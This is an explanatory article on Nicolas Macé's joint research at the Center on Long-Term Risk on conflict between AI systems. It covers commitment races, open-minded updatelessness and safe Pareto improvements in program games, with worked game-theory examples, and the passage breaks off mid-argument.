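# Nicolas Macé's work in the Center on Long-Term Risk's research on conflict between AI systems

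## The 2020 agenda on AI conflict and Macé's place in it

Nicolas Macé is a former theoretical physicist who studied conflict between AI systems at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity that works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. His two main contributions there, both joint work, concern what can go wrong when AI systems make binding commitments. One is about an agent that binds itself to a plan and then thinks of something that would have changed the plan. The other is about when self-interest would lead agents with incompatible demands on each other to avoid the worst result.

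Macé came to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) as a summer research fellow in 2021. An older version of CLR's *Team* page lists him as a researcher in the group on the causes of conflict, studying the mechanisms behind cooperation and conflict. It also says he had previously completed a PhD and a postdoc in theoretical physics. The November 2026 version no longer lists him among the staff, only among the 2021 fellows.

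Macé is an author of six works in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* list. The earliest is a 2022 paper on how evolution shapes preferences about how others fare. Two posts followed in 2023, one on making AI systems less spiteful and one on commitments. A 2024 post and a 2025 conference paper are about bargaining failures, and a second 2025 paper, *Bracketing Cluelessness*, is about how altruists should handle consequences they cannot assess. Macé is first author of three of the six. Jesse Clifton, who headed the causes of conflict group, co-authored all of them, and the questions in most of them come from a research agenda he published in January 2020.

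### What the agenda set out to prevent

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) examines what happens when more than one powerful actor has transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This includes both single systems that pursue their own goals and narrow but powerful tools that humans use. Clifton defines a cooperation failure as a potentially catastrophic loss that such actors bring on themselves when a better outcome was available. Examples include destructive wars, coercion, and social dilemmas, in which each party does what is individually rational and everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated.

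People have long studied cooperation, so Clifton had to explain why AI should call for new theory. One reason is that the more capable the parties are, the more a failed bargain can destroy. Another is that AI systems may have three abilities that people mostly lack. They may be able to make credible commitments, for instance by letting others inspect the code that will decide their behaviour. They may be able to modify themselves, or build successors that will hold to a treaty or a threat. And they may be able to model other agents far more closely than one government can model another. These abilities won't necessarily make promises easier to believe. Clifton points out that AI systems lack the signals of intention that evolution gave humans, such as visible anger.

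These abilities can do good or harm. Enforceable contracts seem to have brought human societies large gains from trade, but the ability to bind oneself also makes threats believable. Clifton lists as one of the agenda's risks that a better theory of commitment could help those who make threats.

Threats also connect research on conflict to CLR's concern with s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni distinguishes suffering that is a by-product of some large project, suffering that agents inflict on purpose, and suffering that comes about without anyone's intervention. Conflict matters mainly for the deliberate kind. If an AI system acts for people who care about preventing suffering, an adversary can pressure it by threatening to create some. Clifton thinks threats against what the system's human overseers ultimately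 value might be much worse than threats against its resources.

A toy game in the agenda shows when a threat leads to harm. If the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. When neither side can commit beforehand, the threatener would only hurt itself by carrying out the threat after a refusal. A target who sees this will refuse, and a threatener who foresees the refusal will not make the threat. But if the threatener binds itself beforehand to carry out the threat, the target has to take it seriously, and if the target is already bound to refuse, the threat is carried out.

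The importance of this work depends partly on values. DiGiovanni grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, so someone who expects the future to go well may prioritize preventing extinction. Its importance also depends on whether there will be several powerful actors. A single dominant AI system would have no rivals to fight, at least after it had achieved dominance, though Clifton doubts that the comparison between concentrated and distributed power is so simple.

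### Why rational parties fight

Clifton's basic model of a carried-out threat is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or drive on. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses a little face (−1) and the other gains a little (+1). If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. The game has three stable outcomes. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other drives on, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In the third, both choose at random. With these payoffs, each then drives on one time in ten, so they crash once in a hundred games on average.

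Mistaken beliefs make things far worse than that. Driving on is the better choice for a driver who thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the other will drive on. If both drivers put that chance at 5%, both will drive on and are certain to crash, even though each reasoned correctly from their beliefs.

Parties to a real dispute can negotiate, and war wastes things they could have shared, so one would expect them to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In a 1995 article that Clifton draws on, the political scientist James Fearon defended three explanations of why rational parties might still fight. They may be unable to commit credibly to peace terms. For example, a state that expects its rival to grow stronger may attack now, because the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. The parties may also have private information about their strength or resolve,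 and reasons to misrepresent it. Or what they are fighting over, such as a holy site, may be impossible to divide.

Robert Powell answered the last of these with what Clifton calls simulated conflict. Suppose that two countries both want a territory worth *d* to each of them, that the first would win a war with probability *p*, and that war would cost each side *c*. Fighting is then worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If they trust a common war simulator, they can run it once and give the whole territory to whichever side wins. Take a territory worth 100, a 60% chance of victory for the first country and war costs of 20 each:

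| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| Real war | 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 | 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 |
| Lottery with the same odds | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 |

Each side expects to do better by 20, exactly the cost of the war it avoids, and nobody has had to divide the territory.

The lottery can fail in two ways, which correspond to Fearon's other two explanations. First, the loser may not accept the result. If the second country loses, it holds nothing, but it would expect 20 from a war, so it will fight unless something binds it to the result. Second, the countries may disagree about the odds. Suppose the first puts its chance of winning a war at 80%, while the second puts the first's chance at only 30%. The first then expects 60 from a war and the second expects 50, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. With that much disagreement, peace would be possible only if war cost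 them at least 25 each. Clifton reports a similar general result by the political scientists Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay. They found that when the parties have private information about their strength and either can walk away from a deal, a peaceful settlement exists only if war is costly enough. Clifton therefore treats credibility and private information as the most plausible of the three causes, and builds much of the agenda on them.

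### Commitment races

Making AI systems better at committing themselves can be dangerous, as the game of Chicken shows. A driver can win by tearing out the steering wheel and throwing it out the window in plain view, since the other driver then faces a car that cannot turn. Both drivers know this, so each wants to do it first, and if they do it at the same moment, they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents that choose purely by expected consequences want to make commitments as soon as possible, and that disaster can follow when they make them too soon. Such agents ignore history, so they respond to a bad set of options in the same way whether or not someone created it maliciously. They will work around a threat that is already locked in, which is why locking one in early is advantageous. But whoever commits first has had the least time to think and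 knows the least about the other side. Kokotajlo described these claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", though according to a later note they had so far stood the test of time.

Openness does not clearly help. A country that watches its rival closely may catch it building a doomsday device before the device is ready. But a driver in a game of chicken gains little by throwing out the steering wheel if nobody can see it, so openness also makes such commitments more worthwhile. Clifton does not settle which effect is stronger.

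The agenda sketches a safer kind of commitment, in which a party vows to carry out a threat only if the other side refuses a particular split, rather than unless the other side hands over the whole prize. If both name the same split, and it gives each more than they could expect from a game of Chicken, both should prefer it, and neither carries out its threat. Clifton calls the mechanism brittle. It fails if the two sides use different rules for working out a fair split or estimate the payoffs slightly differently.

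### Would capable AI systems settle it themselves?

None of this would need human attention now if advanced AI systems could sort it out unaided. Stefan Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021) argues against expecting them to do so just because they share their developers' aims or are very good at bargaining. Torges's worry is bargaining failure, in which parties make incompatible demands and all end up much worse off than under an agreement they could have reached. Shared aims are not enough to prevent it. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments would have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to one.

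The argument about bargaining skill is less obvious. Most disputes have many possible agreements that nobody could improve on without making somebody worse off, and the parties rank them differently. One reasonable rule picks the agreement with the largest total gain, another picks the most equal one, and intelligence does not determine which rule to use. Nor does it determine priors, the probabilities that an agent assigns before it takes its observations into account. Two well-informed systems can start from different priors, so that one believes its threat is credible while the other thinks it is a bluff. The systems could try to agree on a common rule, but every rule favours somebody, so choosing one is another bargaining problem that can fail in the same way.

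Torges cites some evidence that upbringing shapes such rules in people. In experiments where one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject it and leave both with nothing, average offers from Western university students usually fell between 42% and 48%. Across fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25% to 57%. Independently trained AI systems might differ in a similar way. Studies in which people from different cultures play each other mostly find less cooperation, but Torges treats them as weak evidence because distrust of strangers would produce the same result.

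The regress shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee agreement, but it gives little indication of how often intelligent agents would fail to agree. People often settle on conventions without first agreeing on how to choose one, and Torges concedes that advanced systems might reason their way to terms that both can accept. Timing seems more worrying, since training or an early commitment may fix a system's bargaining rule before the system can reconsider it. Torges suggests that developers today may find agreement easier because they cannot yet tell which of them a given rule would favour.

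Clifton returned to the question in 2022 with *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most of what people can do. Clifton accepts that such systems could overcome much of what leads humans to war. They might let rivals inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If they can make strong enough commitments and disclose enough about themselves, a peaceful outcome that all of them would accept is available, but they may still fail to coordinate on it. Each has to choose its commitments without being sure what the others have chosen, and may rationally insist on a narrow range of settlements that turns out to exclude every settlement the other side would accept. Early systems may also be able to start a ruinous conflict well before they can build these safeguards.

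Clifton also considers preferences. Spite makes conflict less bad for the spiteful party. If a country in the example above counted half of every loss to its rival as a gain to itself, a war in which each side lost 20 would be only as bad for it as losing 10. Macé's 2023 post on spite addresses this part of the problem.

### The two strands in Macé's work

Macé's work on commitments takes up a problem that the agenda places under credibility and the foundations of rational agency. Real agents cannot assign probabilities to every possible hypothesis, as textbook rational agents do, because some possibilities never occur to them. Clifton observed that an agent may have good reason to commit itself, for instance to avoid being exploited, yet hesitate if it suspects that its model of the world is incomplete. In a commitment race, it may have to commit anyway. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023),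 Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an agent should do if, after committing itself, it becomes aware of a possibility that would have changed the commitment.

The other strand connects credibility to the agenda's section on peaceful bargaining, where Clifton asks for strategies that avoid conflict and that rational agents would prefer to fighting. One candidate was the surrogate goal, an idea Caspar Oesterheld first proposed at CLR in 2016. The target of a threat adopts an extra goal that it does not really care about, and responds to threats against this goal exactly as it would to threats against its real ones. In the threat game described earlier, the threatener loses 1.9 instead of 2 if it carries out its threat against the surrogate, so it does better to threaten the surrogate. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses nothing instead of 10. The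 scheme works only if the threatener believes that the target will treat the surrogate as real.

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later developed the idea into safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the parties' strategies that leave each party at least as well off as before, whatever the original strategies were. In their 2024 and 2025 papers, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton study these improvements among agents that act through programs able to read each other's code. They examine whether each agent would choose to take part, given its own beliefs and interests.

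## The 2023 proposal on commitments made in ignorance

*Open-minded updatelessness*, which Macé and colleagues published in July 2023, is about an AI system that commits itself too early under pressure from a commitment race. The system might, for example, have committed to a bargaining position before conceiving of its counterpart's idea of fairness. When it later thinks of that idea, it can keep a commitment that now looks like a mistake, or reconsider and perhaps lose what the commitment was meant to secure.

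### Updatelessness and awareness growth

Under most theories of rational choice, an agent should act on everything it knows at the moment of choice. An updateless agent instead picks a policy, a full plan of what to do after each thing it might observe, and judges that policy from an earlier standpoint, which Macé and colleagues call time 0. The agent uses its observations to determine which part of the plan to carry out, but it doesn't reconsider the plan, even when another action now looks better.

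Being updateless helps an agent in bargaining, because a rival has less to gain from locking in a threat early if it knows the agent won't reconsider its plan. A commitment race may therefore give AI systems a reason to become updateless early.

The agent needs a prior to compare policies, and its prior covers only the possibilities it has conceived of. Ordinary learning shifts probability among these possibilities, as when a card player sees an opponent's card. But a player who discovers a rule they had never heard of halfway through a game had assigned that rule no probability at all. This is called awareness growth, and the standard formula for updating cannot handle it. An agent certain that either X or Y is true must remain certain of that whatever it observes, so it can never give any probability to a third possibility, Z, that it thinks of later.

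### Alice and the predictor

Macé and colleagues work through a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor, with slightly different payoffs from Clifton's. The predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before making her own. The predictor chooses its move by foreseeing exactly how Alice would respond to each option. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she dares (drives on), −1 if the predictor dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash.

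If Alice decides after the predictor has dared, she will swerve, because she gets −1 by swerving and −10 by daring. The predictor foresees this and dares. If her policy is to dare whatever happens, the predictor foresees a crash and swerves, and she gets 0. She therefore does better with this policy, even though she would regret it if the predictor dared anyway.

Suppose there is also a type of predictor that dares whatever Alice's policy is. Macé and colleagues call this type crazy, though it need not be irrational, since it may prefer a crash to backing down. Let *p* be Alice's prior probability that her predictor is crazy. If she always dares, a normal predictor swerves and she gets 0, while a crazy one crashes into her and she gets −10, so her expected payoff is −10*p*. If she swerves whenever the predictor dares, both types dare and she gets −1. Swerving is therefore better when *p*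 is above 1/10.

Suppose *p* is only 1/20. Always daring is then worth −0.5, which is better than −1, so Alice adopts that policy. If she sees the predictor dare, she can infer that it is crazy, since a normal one would have swerved. An updateless Alice dares anyway and crashes, because the policy was a good bet at time 0. How often she crashes this way depends on how good her prior was.

### When the crazy type occurs to her too late

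Suppose instead that Alice has never thought of the crazy type. As far as she knows, every predictor is normal, so she plans to dare whatever happens and expects the predictor to swerve, but it dares. Macé and colleagues assume that this makes her think of the crazy type, although they note that she might think of another explanation, such as that her senses deceived her.

A closed-minded agent ignores awareness growth and keeps to its plan, so a closed-minded Alice dares, which risks a crash. Closed-mindedness also doesn't always give an answer, because an agent that discovers a rule forbidding its planned action has no plan left to follow. Macé and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, since the agent could then be open-minded or follow the nearest plan that is still possible.

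An open-minded agent sets a new prior over everything it is now aware of. This is the prior that it now thinks it should have had at time 0. It then switches to the policy that was best by that prior, among those that fit what it has already done. It does not count the dare as evidence that this predictor is crazy, which is why it remains updateless. If Alice considers the two types equally likely, a rule that Macé and colleagues offer only as an unrealistic example, her options look like this:

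| Alice's policy after a dare | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected value at 1/2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

So she swerves. With a new prior below 1/10 she would have dared, just like a closed-minded Alice.

But a normal predictor who foresees this has a reason to dare, because the dare makes Alice think of the crazy type and swerve. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary can do best by making it aware of something, and the agent then switches to a policy that does worse against that adversary than its old one would have.

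They define a second kind of open-minded agent to avoid this. It revises its policy as before unless doing so would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to the policies it accepted before its awareness grew. In this game, that means Alice dares. Daring raises her payoff by 1 against a normal predictor and lowers it by 9 against a crazy one, so her expected payoff under her new prior is −5 instead of −1.

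She cannot have both properties here, because when she sees a dare she doesn't know which type she faces and has to respond to both in the same way. Only daring keeps her safe from the normal predictor, but swerving is best by her new prior. The same conflict can arise whenever an adversary can gain by revealing a fact that changes the agent's mind. For this to happen, changing its mind must be bad for the agent when it faces that adversary, but best on average over all the situations it might have been in.

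Macé and colleagues prefer the version that does best under the new prior, which they call ex-ante optimal, and they accept that others can sometimes exploit it. Their case is fairly strong if Alice trusts her new prior. If she had known about crazy predictors from the start, with the same prior, she would have chosen to swerve, and a normal predictor would have taken the same 1 from her. The predictor that makes her aware of the crazy type therefore gains only what it would have gained from a better-informed Alice.

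The case is weaker if the new prior is bad. If only 2% of predictors are crazy, Alice loses 0.2 on average by always daring and 1 by swerving. A commenter on the post by Macé and colleagues similarly argued that Alice loses value by abandoning her commitment if she gives the crazy type too much weight. The reply was that she is maximizing the right kind of expected value, calculated with the prior she now thinks she should have had. That is true, but it doesn't show that she will set that prior well.

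### Where the new prior comes from

Macé and colleagues do not supply a method for setting priors. Their model takes one as an input. They discuss a popular partial answer, reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. According to this rule, becoming aware of something new should not change the relative probabilities of the possibilities one already knew about. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives the formal condition, where π₀ stands for the old probabilities, π₁ for the new ones, and *E* and *F* for any two events that the agent was already aware of:

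π₁(*E*) / π₁(*F*) = π₀(*E*) / π₀(*F*)

If Alice thought her predictor was twice as likely to be a machine as a human, she should still think so after setting aside some probability for the new type. But the rule does not determine how much she should set aside, which is the only number that matters in the Chicken example. Any value of *p* satisfies the rule, whether above or below 1/10.

There are also objections to the rule itself. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that it cannot be a general requirement of rationality, because becoming aware of something new can give an agent reason to change the relative probabilities of the old possibilities. Suppose Alice thinks that a bargaining partner is equally likely to demand half of a sum or two-thirds of it. Then she thinks of a principle of fairness that would justify two-thirds. She now has some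 reason to consider the larger demand more likely, so she should not keep the old one-to-one ratio. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, goes further and argues that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right results. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani's cases by separating two steps. The agent first works out how its picture of the possibilities has changed, then extends its probabilities to the new picture. A rule like reverse Bayesianism could apply only at the second step.

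Perhaps Alice could avoid the problem by reserving some probability from the start for "something I haven't thought of". The commenter who worried about lost value suggested something like this, and Macé and colleagues agreed that it could make her more cautious about committing. But she would still have to decide what to do once a specific possibility came to mind. Philosophers disagree about how useful such catch-all hypotheses are. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends them and argues that orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate awareness growth as an increase in the agent's ability to tell possibilities apart. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, holds that epistemologists who study degrees of belief still lack a satisfactory account of awareness growth.

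The dare further complicates Alice's case by giving her both a new idea and evidence for it. Open-minded updatelessness requires her to take in the idea but ignore the evidence. *Unforeseen Evidence* formally separates the two effects, as an expansion of awareness followed by ordinary updating, but also notes that becoming aware of something is often informative in itself. When it is, it is not obvious what Alice should ignore.

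### Does the race start again?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had described the danger in *The Commitment Races problem*, doubted that open-mindedness removes it. In the comments on the post by Macé and colleagues, he pointed out that open-minded agents can influence each other's priors. One agent can commit to an outlandish strategy, knowing that the others will then conceive of it, give it substantial weight and adjust their policies accordingly. Each agent would want to do this first.

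The reply, as with the predictor, was that an agent aware of such strategies from the start would also have wanted to yield. Kokotajlo answered that anyone who gives in to threats would also have planned to do so if they had known all along that they would face one, and that they are exploitable all the same. The other side responded that the agent yields because it gives enough prior weight to the possibility of opponents who will not back down, not because it has already seen such an opponent act. They argued that others therefore have an incentive to make the agent aware only of things it would have wanted to know about.

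This answers the objection only if the agent's method of setting priors resists manipulation. Alice changes course once her prior for the crazy type passes 1/10. If she divides her probability equally among the types she can think of, someone can raise the crazy type's probability from 0 to 1/2 just by mentioning it, and can raise the total to 3/4 by describing two more kinds of crazy predictor. A prior based on how such opponents would come to exist would be much harder to move. Macé and colleagues suggest an approach of this kind, in which Alice might think about the evolutionary processes that shape her counterparts' reasoning, but they don't develop it.

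They also leave aside uncertainty about logic and mathematics. A real agent is unsure of many things that it could in principle calculate, including what a rival's program will do. To be updateless about these, it would need a prior over mathematical claims, and nobody knows how it should set one. The reply to Kokotajlo in the comments was that every decision theory that relies on such priors has this problem. The problem still matters a good deal for commitment races, because Kokotajlo originally worried that agents would race while working things out by pure thought, even if they never updated on anything they observed.

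An open-minded agent might not stay that way. Macé and colleagues think it would want to close its mind only if staying open took more computation, led it to beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse, or made other agents treat it worse. The last reason could be powerful in a commitment race. For instance, a closed-minded policy may be easier for others to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

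### Learning against leverage

Any bargaining agent has to balance the value of information against the leverage it gains by not responding to that information. Responding to a rival's actions can help it avoid conflict, but also lets the rival influence what it does. An agent that sticks to a fixed plan keeps its leverage, but may be acting on beliefs that were badly wrong when it made the plan.

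An updateless agent can take in any information and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted, so it never has to stay ignorant to remain consistent. But it does have to decide in advance, from its prior, which information may affect its actions. Two agents with different priors may decide differently and end up in conflict, and an agent that has thought about commitment races for only three seconds is poorly placed to make this decision. Open-mindedness lets the agent correct mistakes that come from a possibility missing from its prior, but the agent still has to choose how much other information should influence it.

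Demski argued in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that updateless agents need more room to learn than this. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should follow the policy that is best according to its prior. The standard test case is the counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing tails.

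In Demski's example, Omega comes back every week and asks for money again because of the same coin toss. An updateless agent pays every time, to benefit a world in which the coin landed heads. The agent that Macé and colleagues describe would presumably do the same, since its prior already included both outcomes of the toss and it hasn't thought of any new possibilities since.

Broad priors make this worse, but an agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world it lives in. Demski imagines an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance to a world run by lizards, who give large rewards to anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. Even after the agent learns that it lives on Earth, it may refuse Omega's offer because refusing is part of the policy the lizards would reward.

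One commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* replied that ordinary Bayesian agents have a similar problem. Such an agent might avoid apples all its life in case a god rewards this after death. Another commenter pointed out that lizards who punish a policy might cancel out those who reward it. Demski admitted overstating how common the problem was, but maintained that it is worse for updateless agents.

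An example from the same discussion shows why. An AI does not know whether puppies or rainbows are valuable, and considers the two equally likely. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. If the AI can find out which is right, its best policy is to do so and act accordingly, which is worth 95 on average, so updatelessness does no harm. But suppose the value under each hypothesis also includes what the AI would have made if the other had been true. Making rainbows in both cases is then worth 200 if rainbows are valuable and 0 otherwise, an average of 100, while following the evidence is still worth 95, so the AI makes rainbows whatever it learns.

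Demski considers a rule by which the agent eventually takes each observation into account, only with a delay, but does not firmly endorse it. Another idea is to let the possible worlds bargain with each other. In a small example, Omega comes five times to an agent with $500, and the agent maximizes its final wealth on heads multiplied by its final wealth on tails. It does best by paying twice and then refusing:

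| Times the agent pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |

Demski's main argument for changing the prior does not depend on either scheme. Suppose people wanted to give an AI humanity's own prior but had only narrowed it down to two candidates, one of them disastrous. They would surely want the AI to learn which was right rather than compromise between the two forever. Demski thinks people are in the same position with their own priors, because they are still working out which prior they should have. One of the 2023 post's co-authors commented that the original proposal already allowed for this. An open-minded agent could revise its prior because it had thought of new possibilities or reflected on how to set priors.

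Commenters on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* returned to the trade-off between learning and leverage. One insisted that nobody can have the benefits of both on the same question. Demski answered that an agent facing many similar decisions can update in some and not in others. That seems right for repeated muggings, but it helps less with a commitment that an AI system makes once and cannot undo. Under a proposal in a later comment, agents would be updateless about the physical world but continue to learn about logic. They could then keep thinking, but Kokotajlo's worry was about races that take place through thinking.

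It was also unclear in 2024 whether an updateless agent would choose to remain updateless, and Demski knew of no theorem showing that it would. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) have since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory.

### Being open to better philosophy

*Clarifying 'wisdom'* (DiGiovanni, June 2025) took open-mindedness further. DiGiovanni's concern is that AI systems that share their developers' aims could still make irreversible mistakes in unfamiliar situations, such as bargaining with distant civilizations that they can only reason about. What counts as a mistake depends on views about rational belief and choice that no experiment can check, so the natural instruction to become wiser first may not be enough. In a short dialogue, one copy of an AI assigns a probability of 0.213 to a claim about distant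 minds. The other copy asks why it trusts the principles behind that number, and the first can only say that they have worked before, which relies on a principle that also needs support.

DiGiovanni therefore doubts that people can leave all such questions to future AI systems, because the first systems they defer to will start with some attitude to these questions and may pass it on to their successors. Clifton suggested a corresponding change to open-minded updatelessness, in which the agent should be willing to revise its plans in light of any improvement that a maximally wise version of itself would endorse, not just new possibilities or new principles for setting priors.

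An AI's commitment to do what its wisest self would have wanted at time 0 is hard to write down without building in today's assumptions. For example, the AI might define its wisest self as the one with the best prior. If it later concludes that rational belief isn't a matter of priors at all, it will already be locked into a view it rejects. DiGiovanni also points out that an AI under competitive pressure may fix some of its decisions before working out what being open-minded requires.

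## The 2024–2025 result on avoiding the worst bargaining failures

Safe Pareto improvements began as an answer to a problem about delegation. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament lets an expert commission decide whether to send the army to claim it. If both commissions send armies, the countries fight a devastating war. The parliaments trust their commissions but cannot say how likely war is.

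The parliaments can still improve on letting the commissions decide. Each parliament tells its commission not to raise an army and to choose only between sending the country's leader to claim the desert and not claiming it. The commission must also treat a clash between the two leaders as being as bad as war. The commissions now face the same decision under different labels, so they should choose as they would have before. Whenever they would have gone to war, two unarmed leaders make rival claims instead. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the matching one, since otherwise an army could take the desert unopposed. Neither country can end up worse off than by default, which makes the change a safe Pareto improvement (SPI).

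This left two gaps. The first is the SPI selection problem. Most conflicts allow many SPIs, and the parties may want different ones. For example, two countries might both accept a lottery in place of a war, as in simulated conflict, but one insists on odds that match its chance of winning and the other insists on even odds. If they cannot agree, they fight after all. Second, it was unclear whether each party would want an SPI at all. The parliaments in the example have no probabilities for what the commissions will do, but a party that does have them may expect its rival to back down, and may worry that a milder fallback would reduce its bargaining power.

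*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) addresses both gaps. It appeared at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. In the first version, from March 2024, DiGiovanni and Clifton were the only authors and thanked Macé for comments. Macé was the third author by July 2024, when he presented the result in the post *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* and abbreviated the three authors' names as "DCM".

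### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player simultaneously submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other's code as input and returns an action, so it is a conditional commitment, such as "I will do this if you have committed to that". DiGiovanni and colleagues compare these commitments to climate bills that bind a country only if other countries pass bills with certain terms.

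Earlier work showed that such programs can make cooperation stable. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. One program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get 2, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. Both players submitting it is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's choice is a best reply to what the other actually does.

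Nash equilibrium is a poor tool for studying bargaining failure, because it assumes that the players' choices already fit together. DiGiovanni and colleagues use subjective equilibrium instead. Each player *i* has beliefs β*ᵢ* about which program *pⱼ* the other will submit, and chooses the program *pᵢ* that maximizes

E[*Uᵢ*(*pᵢ*, *pⱼ*)], with *pⱼ* drawn from β*ᵢ*.

The beliefs can be wrong, so both players can do the best they can by their own lights and still end up with nothing.

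The Scheduling Game shows how. Ann and Ben want to meet, and each leaves the arrangements to an AI assistant. The assistants each name one of three slots, and the meeting takes place only if they name the same one. Ann's payoff comes first:

| | Ben's assistant: Slot 1 | Ben's assistant: Slot 2 | Ben's assistant: Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's assistant: Slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Ann's assistant: Slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
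| Ann's assistant: Slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Ann thinks Ben has submitted one of two programs. One always names Slot 2. The other is flexible and names Slot 1 if Ann's program is "always Slot 1", and Slot 2 otherwise. Ben would have good reason to choose the flexible program, because it gets him Slot 2 from anyone who gives in and avoids a mismatch with anyone who won't.

If Ann submits "always Slot 1", she gets 3 against the flexible program and 0 against the stubborn one. Any other program gets her at most 1 against either. So insisting is her best choice if she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that Ben's program is flexible. If Ben has the same beliefs about Ann, he insists on Slot 2, and both get 0. They could have written programs that respond to each other, but given their beliefs, neither had a reason to.

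### A program that renegotiates

DiGiovanni and colleagues' remedy is to wrap the program that a player would have used anyway, the default program, in a second one that looks for something better when the defaults clash. The wrapper needs a renegotiation function, a rule that assigns to each outcome a replacement that is at least as good for both players. Ann's renegotiation program then runs as follows:

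1. Check whether Ben's program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run Ann's default program against it and stop.
2. If it is, work out what the two default programs would do against each other. Here they would name Slot 1 and Slot 2, for a payoff of (0, 0).
3. Apply both renegotiation functions to that outcome and compare the replacements.
4. If the replacements are the same, play Ann's part in it. If they differ, play Ann's part in the default outcome.

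If both functions replace every mismatch with Slot 3, Ann and Ben get 1 each. When both players use the same function, adding the wrappers is an SPI whatever the default programs are, because the wrappers only replace an outcome with one at least as good for both players.

Ann also has to want the wrapper before she knows what Ben has done. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that using it never lowers her expected payoff if she is certain that Ben's program won't punish her for it. Not punishing her means that if the two programs reach no deal, Ben's program responds exactly as it would have to her default program. The wrapper then changes nothing unless there is a deal, in which case she does at least as well as she would have without it. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a player who is indifferent will choose to renegotiate.

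Taken literally, the example violates the no-punishment assumption. Ben's flexible program yields only to the exact code "always Slot 1", and Ann's program no longer matches that code once she adds a wrapper. For the assumption to hold, Ben's program would have to check the default program inside the wrapper and respond to that.

### From single proposals to sets

The wrapper does not solve the selection problem. If Ann's function replaces a mismatch with Slot 1 and Ben's replaces it with Slot 3, both still get 0. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes. The outcomes that appear in both sets form the agreement set. If it isn't empty, a selection function picks an outcome from it such that no other outcome in the set would make one player better off without making the other worse off. The assistants may also use joint lotteries, such as a coin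 toss between Slots 1 and 2, which gives each person 2 on average.

With a set, Ann can hold out for her favourite slot and still have a fallback. Suppose she accepts any outcome that gives Ben at most 1, which includes Slot 1 and Slot 3. If Ben accepts only outcomes that give Ann at most 1, the best outcome they both accept is Slot 3. If Ben also accepts Slot 1, the selection function picks Slot 1 and Ann gets 3.

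DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that Ann and Ben have no reason to fight over the selection function, because a player who dislikes a function can make up for it by accepting fewer outcomes. The players could reach the same results under any selection function. They still have to use the same function, but agreeing on one is mostly a matter of coordination, like choosing a common programming language.

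Sets alone don't guarantee either player a decent result. Suppose that Ann is greedier and accepts only outcomes that give Ben at most ½. Should she also accept (1, 1)? It depends on what Ben accepts:

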